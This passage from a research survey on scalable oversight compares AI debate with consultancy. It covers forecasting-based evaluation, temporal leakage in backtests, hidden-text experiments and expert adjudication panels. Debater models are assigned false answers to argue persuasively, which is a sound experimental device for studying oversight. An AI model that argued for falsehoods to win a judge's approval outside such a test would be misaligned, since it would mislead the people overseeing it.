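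For real forecasts, the number of questions needed seems to fall between these. In one test, Bosse and colleagues had a model research several smaller questions before answering the main one. Its Brier score on 500 questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly redrew the 500 questions at random with replacement, this method scored better in 94.4% of the draws, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If the differences across draws were roughly normal, the per-question difference in score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, and detecting a difference of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 1,260 questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus on about 1,500 Polymarket questions and found the newer one worse by 0.009, a statistically significant difference. A difference of 0.004 between two versions of Claude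 Sonnet, on a somewhat smaller set, was not significant.

These counts also assume that the questions are independent. Of the 1,499 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could have decided many of them. If questions come in groups of ten, and score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed rises from 784 to about 1,490. Shared causes also let a forecaster score well by gambling on one outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster can pick one winner of the 2024 election, answer every question as if that result were certain, and have an even chance of a very high score. A judge who did the same could make an unreliable protocol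 look excellent.

The workload is manageable if AI systems do most of it. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average in Bosse and colleagues' sample, so checking 784 answers would take about 170 hours. Each question also needs a debate and a consultancy, for a total of 1,568 sessions, which is a lot to ask of human judges.

### Disputes that have already been settled

An experimenter who asks about next quarter's events has to wait three months for the answer, but the long-term effect of a school programme may take a decade to establish, and by then nobody will be using the models that took part. The experimenter can instead take an old dispute that later evidence has settled, give the participants only the evidence available at the time, and score them immediately. Forecasting researchers call this backtesting.

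Besides being fast, backtesting lets the experimenter choose questions on which experts demonstrably disagreed. Disagreement on an old question may already be on record in editorials, surveys or conflicting guidelines, whereas a forward-looking question requires someone to survey the experts.

Medicine could supply disputes that later evidence has settled. Suppose cardiologists disagreed for years about whether a drug prevented heart attacks, until a large randomised trial found that it did not. The experimenter could assemble the studies published before the trial, have two models debate the question, and use the trial's result as the answer key. But if the test included only treatments that were later abandoned, a judge who noticed the pattern could answer "it doesn't work" every time and be right. The experimenter would need about as many disputes in which the trial showed that the treatment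 worked.

Replication projects, in which researchers repeat published experiments to see whether the results hold up, avoid that problem if they report both successes and failures. In a project called repliCATS, groups of experts predict how reliable published findings are. Schneider and Schramm cite it as part of the evidence that discussion improves the calibration of human forecasts even when everyone has the same background material. (Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.) A replication is only one more study, so the resolution rule has to define success beforehand. An expert could also reasonably still believe the original result after a failed replication.

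Researchers have made the most progress with predictions about AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) extracted pairs of competing methods from conference papers. A forecaster reads a description of both methods, without results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It predicted correctly on 77% of 1,585 test pairs in which at least one method had appeared after the model's training data ended.

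They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five of them predict the outcome for each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance, while the trained model was right on 64.4%. Individual researchers agreed with their own group's majority about 75% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins. The experts were therefore close to evenly split on many pairs, even though an experiment had already settled every one. That makes the pairs a promising source of questions for a debate experiment. They are not fully contested questions, however, because the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each and never discussed their differences, so some of the disagreement may have been error.

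Most of the comparisons with experts use small samples. On 45 pairs, the model got seven more right than the majority vote did. Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen. It got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, followed this up with 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards in natural language processing. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reached 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right method in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. However, the test pairs came from the same years as the training pairs, so the test doesn't show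 whether the model can predict results from after its training period.

Mule and colleagues built another test from papers published in 2024 or later, and the trained model's accuracy fell to 45.7%. The drop could mean that the earlier success depended on knowledge of the period, but the new pairs also came from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, and included close contests that the main test had left out. GPT-5, which had not been trained on either set, also fell, from 61.1% to 46.0%, so at least part of the drop probably comes from harder or less familiar questions. Because the experiment changed the date, the field and the difficulty together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

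### How the answer gets back in

A backtest is informative only if the participants lack the later evidence. Temporal leakage occurs when a model has access, through training or search, to information from after the date at which it is supposed to be judging. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the material given to a model from leakage through its training data. Paleka and colleagues add a third route, the choice of question.

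Their example of the third route is a question someone might have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" An experimenter in 2025 could include it, since the answer was known to be "no". But a forecaster who knew the test was taking place in 2025 could work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced in this way. Experimenters can avoid the problem by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

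Search engines can reveal later information even when the experimenter restricts the dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had reason to look up before the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, the engine ranked them using what people found important later. Another search, restricted to pages from January to September 2024, returned one that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

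An experimenter can replace search with a fixed dossier, but whoever writes the dossier knows how the dispute ended. Wen and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of competing methods from papers that contained the results, with instructions to leave the results out. Mule and colleagues checked their own descriptions by hand and removed or corrected any leftover results they found. A checker can spot a leftover percentage more easily than a slight difference in how carefully the winning method is described.

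Leakage through training is harder to prevent. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but the date is approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date and place of their meeting on 15 November. They can't be sure this was leakage, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit and the answer may have been a guess. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

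Uncertain training cutoffs affect some of the results above. Schneider and Schramm state that all their models' training data ended before the questions were published. But Li and colleagues estimate that the cutoff of one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was July 2025, after the tournament's quarter had ended. If that is right, Sonnet's training data may have included some of the outcomes, and Sonnet may have passed them on to the other two models during the exchange. That would improve the mixed groups but not the groups of identical copies, which is the pattern Schneider and Schramm found. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the experiment can't rule it out.

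Leakage could favour debate over consultancy. Suppose a model argues more convincingly for the right answer when that answer was in its training data. One of the two debaters is always assigned the right answer, while a consultant is assigned it only half the time, so the judge hears the convincing case more often in a debate. Debate could then beat consultancy because of the models' training data, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had helped the judge weigh the evidence. Using a judge whose training ended before the dispute was settled would not solve the problem, because the debaters' training data might still include the answer.

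### How far an experimenter can measure leakage

The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores much better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five leading models using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still failed, scoring up to 0.061 better on the older questions. A model legitimately has more relevant knowledge about events soon after its cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

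Passing the check is no more reassuring. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone are compatible with almost any amount of leakage. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score. Collecting more questions doesn't narrow this range. Li and colleagues found little difference between earlier and later questions for the Claude models and took this as a sign that memory played a small part overall, but by Zhang and Stadie's argument that doesn't follow. Their dividing line of 30 June 2025 also falls before the cutoffs they list for three of the four Claude models.

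Measuring leakage therefore requires information from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to get it. If the cutoff date is known, the experimenter can look for a sudden jump in the scores at that date, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. The experimenter can also compare the model with another that can't have seen the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge ages at a similar rate.

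They tested these methods by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for only one copy. Each question had a random number of documents, from none to 64. On questions with none, the two copies scored about the same. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

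A single document thus had as large an effect as the whole advantage of debate in the 784-question calculation. Even a faint memory can greatly reduce the penalty because the Brier score squares the error. For example, a model with no memory of an event might give it a 40% chance, which would score 0.36 if the event happened. If a trace of memory moved the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score would fall by three quarters, to 0.09.

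The gains were also concentrated on hard questions. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the 20% of questions where the copy without outcomes did worst and 0.010 on the 20% where it did best. Old expert disputes are likely to resemble the hardest 20%, especially if the answer surprised people and got wide press coverage.

When Zhang and Stadie applied the methods to released models, they found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its stated cutoff of December 2025, which they interpret as a sign of leakage. They found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their cutoffs. But the smallest effect these comparisons could reliably detect was between 0.05 and 0.11, at least five times the 0.01 difference between debate and consultancy that an experimenter might be looking for. The available methods can detect heavy leakage, but they can't show that a backtest is clean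 enough to measure such a small difference.

The World Cup forecasts needed no such correction, because the matches had not yet been played. Waiting for outcomes is safer than backtesting when the differences between protocols are small. Backtests are more useful for trying out a procedure, or for measuring effects too large for leakage to explain.

### Which disputes resolve, and what an outcome can show

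Questions that resolve are an unrepresentative sample of the questions people argue about. Bosse and colleagues kept about 11% of their draft questions, and they kept a draft only if it was nearly certain that an agent could find the answer. The remaining questions are mostly about regulation, markets, diplomacy and court cases, with little on science. Many are about whether an institution will follow through on an announcement within three months, and the answer is almost always "no". A judge could learn to do well on such questions without getting better at weighing conflicting studies.

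Events can also remove a question after it has entered the oversight test. If the school district abandons the tutoring programme because it seems to be failing, it may never run the May 2028 test, and the experimenter would then have to cancel the question. Such cancellations would leave a sample in which programmes look better than they are. The experimenter can at least report how many questions dropped out and why, and score those questions in some other way.

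A resolution rule may also settle a narrower question than the one in dispute. Experts who disagree about whether tutoring raises test scores might all accept that these lottery winners will gain three points on this test. They could still disagree about whether the gain would appear in other cities, or whether points on a mathematics test are the right measure.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was reasonable. If a judge gives the tutoring question 70% and the gain fails to appear, the judge may still have weighed the evidence correctly, since events with a true probability of 70% don't happen 30% of the time. Over many questions, the experimenter can check whether the judge's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. This evaluates the judge or the protocol, but it doesn't show whether the judge handled any particular dispute well.

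The same uncertainty limits what delayed resolution can measure about the debaters. Researchers want to know the agent score difference, which is how much more a protocol rewards an AI system for arguing the true answer than for arguing the false one. Suppose each debater's reward is the final probability the judge assigns to its answer, and the judge is ideal, assigning 70% when the true probability is 70%. The debater arguing the true answer receives 0.7 in seven cases out of ten and 0.3 in the other three, for an average of 0.58. The debater arguing the false answer averages 0.42. The agent score difference is only 0.16, although nobody could have judged better on the available evidence. It would be zero if both answers were equally likely, and it could approach 1 on a settled question, where the evidence can justify near-certainty. A low score difference on unresolved questions may therefore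 come from the uncertainty of the questions rather than a fault in the debate.

Later events do not settle value judgments, so the May 2028 test can't show whether the money would have been better spent on music lessons. Substituting a question that later events do settle, such as whether the school board will renew the programme in 2029, would test whether the judge can predict the board's decision. The board may decide for budgetary or political reasons, and the three dissenting experts could still consider its decision a mistake.

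## Can the experimenter hide a known answer from the judge?

An experimenter who doesn't want to wait until May 2028 can choose a question that already has an answer and hide from the judge the material that reveals it. With this hidden-information design, the experimenter can score the judge against the known answer on the same day. Much as on a contested question, the judge faces two confident advocates and conflicting evidence, and can't look up who is right.

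In the New York experiment, which had this design, the judge saw only the debaters' speeches and software-checked quotations from a QuALITY story. Suppose the question is why a pilot returns to an abandoned moon. One debater claims the pilot went back for ore and quotes a line where he works out its price. The other claims he went back for his brother and quotes a promise to return. The software confirms that both lines are in the story, but it can't confirm that either explains the journey. If the second debater then finds a passage where the pilot dumps the ore to make room for a passenger, the judge has good reason to favour the brother. The test measures whether such an exchange reveals enough of the story for a judge who has never read it to choose the correct answer.

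The experimenter can also show the story to some judges, and so compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy both with and without the story. Suppose judges get 52% of questions right without the story, 92% with it, and 80% after a debate. The debate has then closed 28 points of the 40-point gap, or 70%. If judges already get 75% right without the story, they know or can guess many of the answers, and the experimenter has hidden very little.

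### Experiments with hidden texts

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the first debate experiments on QuALITY, in which human debaters wrote only one or two turns each, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The New York team's later debates between humans did better than consultancy, but debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

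In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate QuALITY questions. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to the summary in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Judges also became more accurate when the experimenters optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, which was encouraging because the extra persuasiveness could have helped the dishonest debater just as much.

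Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held beyond QuALITY. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing tests, used Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant, and had four models judge, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the tests, the judge could not see an article that the debaters had. On these, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than alone. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

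In the other tests, the experimenters hid nothing from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, but on the text-only tests it gave little or no advantage over a judge answering alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. All these models are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the scores.

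Consultancy is easy to beat in these experiments because the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 88% of the hidden-article questions. Judges in these sessions were more accurate on those questions than judges of a debate. But when the consultant chose wrongly, judges tended to believe it, whereas in a debate the opposing debater often alerted them to the mistake.

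These experiments also measure the agent score difference, the extra reward for arguing the true answer. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and each side is true equally often, the difference is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's accuracy. In the New York experiment, accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy, which gives differences of 0.68 and 0.48. Kenton and colleagues instead measured the advantage by giving each model two chess-style ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect ones. Every model's rating was higher for correct answers.

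### When the judge can see the whole problem

Two experiments from 2026 gave the judge all the information the debaters had. In the first, published by Elasky and Nakasako in February, models wrote computer programs or solved ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. A weaker model judged the solutions. Automatic tests or the puzzle's stored solution determined which solutions were correct. The debaters chose their own positions, so both could be right or both wrong.

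Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in four, and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, they did at least as well when they saw the proposed solutions without the speeches.

The worst results came from programming tasks on which both debaters, copies of GPT-5-mini, had written faulty code. The judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the right verdict in 11% of these debates, compared with 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Both sides of a contested question may be wrong too, but the QuALITY experiments can't detect this mistake by the judge because one of their debaters is always right.

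Even these tasks needed a better answer key, because 171 of the 1,140 original programming tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Fixing these faults raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Debates had helped expose the faults, because two models that disagreed about a solution were often reading the instructions differently.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported more favourable results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One model proposed a solution, a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Consultancy in this experiment had a proposer but no critic. The experiment used 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier set. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so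 a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score, debate against consultancy (points) | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
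| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the solution itself in a reviewed set of correct verdicts. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The critic in those pairings was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims.

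The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the gain depended partly on the wording of the prompt. A simpler prompt halved the first figure in the table to 7.3 points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds changed few verdicts.

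A judge in a programming dispute can check an objection by tracing the code on an example that should break it. If two economists disagree about how far to trust a school study without random assignment, a judge can confirm that the pupils weren't assigned at random but has no similar way to find out how much that matters. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that the May result extends to such disputes.

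### Claims that the public disputes

Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which ordinary people disagreed strongly but the scientific literature could supply an answer key. They started from a collection of claims that experts had checked against journal articles, filtered it with GPT-4o and by hand, and kept 121. One claim was that cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalized patients.

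The 68 judges came from a pool of 650 survey respondents. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. In one protocol, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one for "true" and one for "false". In the other, a single copy acted as consultant. The models could cite a pool of sources, including unreliable ones that supported the false version of a claim. The judges didn't receive the articles behind the answer key, so they had to rely on what the models told them. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

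| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as greatest for mainstream judges, but the gap between debate and consultancy is wider for that group because consultancy made them worse, while it made sceptical judges somewhat better. For sceptical judges, the difference between the protocols could be chance, and so could the difference between the two groups of judges (p = 0.13 in a statistical model).

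Most of the harm from consultancy occurred when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In 140 such sessions, judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Across all consultancy sessions, consultants won 84% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 63% when arguing for the wrong one. The difference between these rates, called the agent score difference, was about 0.21, compared with 0.40 in debate.

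The judges' confidence followed a similar pattern, with their average Brier score improving from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsening from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

Several features of the experiment may have helped debate. All 68 judges did their consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than accuracy before the consultancies, but a careful judge might gain more from the same arguments. The quotations were also less trustworthy than in the QuALITY experiments, because GPT-4o had expanded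 the search results that the debaters quoted from.

Experts agreed on the answers, although the claims were controversial in public. The filter also removed claims whose truth might have changed since the start of the pandemic, which probably excluded some on which scientific opinion was still changing. Although the judges held opposing general views, the two groups started with almost the same accuracy. A person who trusts masks in general has no particular advantage in judging a claim about cloth masks. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with different outlooks, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief.

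### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tied the general belief more closely to the answer. Each of their ten little-known topics has a true and a false general view. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the false view is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. The judge then chooses between two specific statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true one is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Someone with the false general view will tend to find the false statement more plausible, since there would have been nothing to ban. Across the human experiments, judges' general and specific beliefs matched about 67% of the time before they heard any arguments.

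Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements. This experiment involved no hidden document. The judges were members of the public who were told not to look anything up, and each judged only one session.

| Judges' general belief | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, incorrect belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
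| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, incorrect belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain across all debate judges was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). The gain was not significant within either belief group alone, though it was larger among judges who began with the wrong belief. Debate moved about 21% of judges from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% from right to wrong. Consultancy moved 20% from wrong to right and 23% from right to wrong. Consultancy judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly.

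The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the evidence that judges improved during debate. The debate judges started ten points below the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points above them, but with groups this small, a gap that size could easily be chance (a simple test on the final answers gives a p-value of about 0.25). After the debate, most judges who had begun with the wrong general belief still chose the wrong statement.

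The results were mixed for AI judges. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. High accuracy before the debate suggests that these facts were in the models' training data. An experimenter can keep a lay person ignorant of an obscure fact by asking them not to search for it, but that doesn't work on a model already trained on it.

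Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but three other proprietary models showed no significant change. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was instructed to hold the incorrect belief. The instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

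Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss their verdicts didn't raise accuracy further. Larger panels were tested only with AI judges, and going from three judges to seven produced no significant improvement under any voting or discussion method. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels' members also had different assigned personalities, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped.

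### Case files and withheld records

A well-informed reader could find or confirm the answer to every question so far. To make a question more like a contested one, an experimenter could build a case where informed readers disagree until they see one more piece of evidence.

The experimenter can write a fictional case file and plant the deciding fact in it. Suppose the file describes a tutoring programme in an invented school district, with test scores, attendance records, interviews with teachers and two conflicting evaluations. The experimenter has decided that the programme doesn't work and that scores rose only because several schools excused their weakest pupils from the second test. One document, a memo from a testing office, reveals this.

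To check that the case works as intended, the experimenter would then have ten experts read the file without the memo, and keep the case only if at least three answer "yes" and at least three answer "no". Another ten would read the complete file, and at least nine would have to reach the planted answer. Screening 100 cases this way would be expensive because it would take 2,000 expert readings.

What the test measures depends on who sees the memo. If the debaters have it and the judge doesn't, the honest debater can win by quoting it, much as in the QuALITY experiments. If nobody has it, the debaters and the judge must all weigh the same incomplete file, which is more like a real dispute among experts. However, that file may point to the wrong answer, and then a judge who weighs it well will be marked wrong. The experimenter would need many cases to average out this bad luck, just as with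 forecasts.

An invented file can also look like a puzzle. If the surprising detail always decides the case, judges will learn to look for it and ignore everything else, so some files would need a surprising detail that doesn't matter.

The experimenter could instead use a real case and withhold the record that settled it. For example, doctors may have disagreed about whether a shadow on a patient's lung was an infection or a tumour until a biopsy gave the answer. The debaters and the judge would receive the notes from before the biopsy. This resembles the old disputes with evidence cut off at a date, but a private record is less likely to have entered a model's training data. The notes would need careful editing, because any mention of a later appointment with a cancer specialist would reveal the result. The sample would also be unusual, since doctors order biopsies mainly when they already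 suspect a tumour.

| Version | What the judge lacks | Source of the key | Used in the experiments above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story or article | The text | Readers of the text | Yes: the New York team, Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues |
| Publicly disputed claim | The scientific articles | Experts' checks against the literature | Yes: Rahman and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar fact | Knowledge of the subject | Published sources | Yes: Carro and colleagues |
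| Fictional case file | The planted fact | The experimenter's design | No |
| Real case | The deciding record | The record | No |

### Missing facts or different weights

The main objection to hidden-information designs is that they make a question hard for a different reason than the one that divides experts. The judge of a QuALITY debate is uncertain because they have not read the story. Experts who disagree about a tutoring programme may have read all the same studies and trust them to different degrees. If debate works by giving the judge missing facts, its success with hidden stories is little evidence that it would help with the experts' kind of disagreement.

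Several results support the objection. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier QuALITY experiments, debate's advantage weakened once the judge could see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than assessing it. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their mixed results with AI judges. They think debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

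On the other hand, people who supervise AI systems often lack the facts. A school board member who asks two models about the tutoring programme probably hasn't read any of the evaluations. A protocol that shows that person the right findings is useful, even if it can't settle the experts' disagreement. In the May 2026 experiment, debate also produced gains in three of five pairings with nothing hidden from the judge, so supplying missing facts can't be the only way it helps.

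An experimenter can separate the two effects by varying both the protocol and what the judge can see. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| | Judge answers alone | Judge reads a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the case file | 50% | 80% |
| With the case file | 75% | 79% |

Debate adds 30 points in the first row, but most of that comes from telling the judge what is in the file. The four-point gain in the second row is a better estimate of how much debate helps someone weigh evidence they already have. Kenton and colleagues ran three of these four conditions in their hidden-article tests, omitting debate before a judge who could also read the article.

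For a dispute about how to weigh evidence, the experimenter would fill the second row using cases in which nobody sees the deciding fact. If the cases are fictional, the experimenter also has to decide which evidence is right. For example, each file might contain a small randomised trial that finds no gain and a larger study without random assignment that finds a big one. A judge who automatically trusts randomised trials gets a perfect score if the trial is right in every file, but does no better than chance if it is right in half of them. How often such trials are right is much of what the experts disagree about, so the experimenter would be building one side's opinion into the answer key. With real cases, the withheld records determine how often the trial is right, but this works only for disputes in which somebody eventually obtained a record that could settle them.

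## Can an expert panel settle a disputed question by giving written reasons?

In many disputes, the experimenter has no record to withhold and no later event to wait for, but can ask experts to set the answer. In an adjudication panel, experts first answer independently, then discuss their differences and record either a verdict or a lasting disagreement. Medical researchers often use such panels to create answer keys for testing AI systems that read scans, because many scans come without a definitive diagnosis.

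For the factual half of the tutoring question, a panel might work like this.

1. The experimenter gives ten experts the same studies and a fixed question: did the programme raise mathematics scores by at least three points in its first year?
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down a reason. Eight say yes and two say no.
3. The experimenter shows everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
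4. The experts discuss the differences. One of the eight discovers that she took a gain over two years for a gain over one.
5. Each expert answers again and states what changed or why nothing did. She switches to no, and the other nine keep their answers.
6. The panel records a split of seven to three, with the dissenters' reason, which is that they trust the small randomised trial more than the larger study.

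A majority vote would stop after the second step and record "yes". The Delphi method also keeps experts anonymous and has them revise their answers over several rounds, but they communicate through a facilitator, whereas experts on an adjudication panel read one another's reasons directly. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the facilitator summarises each position after a round and discards comments that seem irrelevant. This keeps the exchange short, but a facilitator who misjudges a comment can remove an argument that would have changed the verdict.

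### How often discussion changes the answer

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority vote with adjudication for grading photographs of the retina on a five-step scale of damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists each graded 1,813 images alone, then discussed every image on which they differed until they agreed. The agreed grade differed from the majority vote on 113 images, about 6%. Discussion raised the severity in 97 of these, including 22 that went from no disease to moderate disease. The majority vote had missed 12% of the cases that the agreed grades rated moderate or worse.

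Many of the corrected errors were probably simple oversights. Three ophthalmologists had graded the same images, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' agreed grade on 193. A specialist who reviewed these found that in 69 of them the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39, the disagreement was about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

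Discussion doesn't always matter this much. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compares labels that pathologists reached by consensus with labels settled by a third pathologist's vote. The two sets differed by 0.22% in the total number of dividing cells, and models did equally well with either.

Schaekermann and colleagues found far more lasting disagreement over sleep recordings. They formed twelve panels of three sleep technologists and gave each panel one patient's overnight recording. Each technologist assigned every 30-second stretch to one of five sleep stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches (44%), then took turns reviewing those stretches with the others' labels and reasons in view. After three rounds, they still disagreed on 1,667 of the disputed stretches (37%). But each technologist had only one turn, so the first reviewer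 never responded to the other two's arguments. Some of those disputes might have ended with another round.

### What written reasons add

When one panelist gives a reason for an answer, the others can check it. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) describes a chest X-ray on which most of a panel at first saw no enlargement of the heart, so a majority vote would have recorded none. The dissenting radiologist then measured the heart's width against the chest's, and the others changed their answers to agree.

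Reasons also show how an expert interpreted the question. In the retina study, some of the specialists flagged possible swelling if fatty deposits lay within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, but the study's protocol for those images required the deposits to lie within one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) The specialists could agree on where the deposits were and still give different answers. They reassessed the images under the narrower definition, but Krause and colleagues used the wider one for another image set. The same photograph could therefore have a different correct answer in each set, and a key that lists only the answers would not show why.

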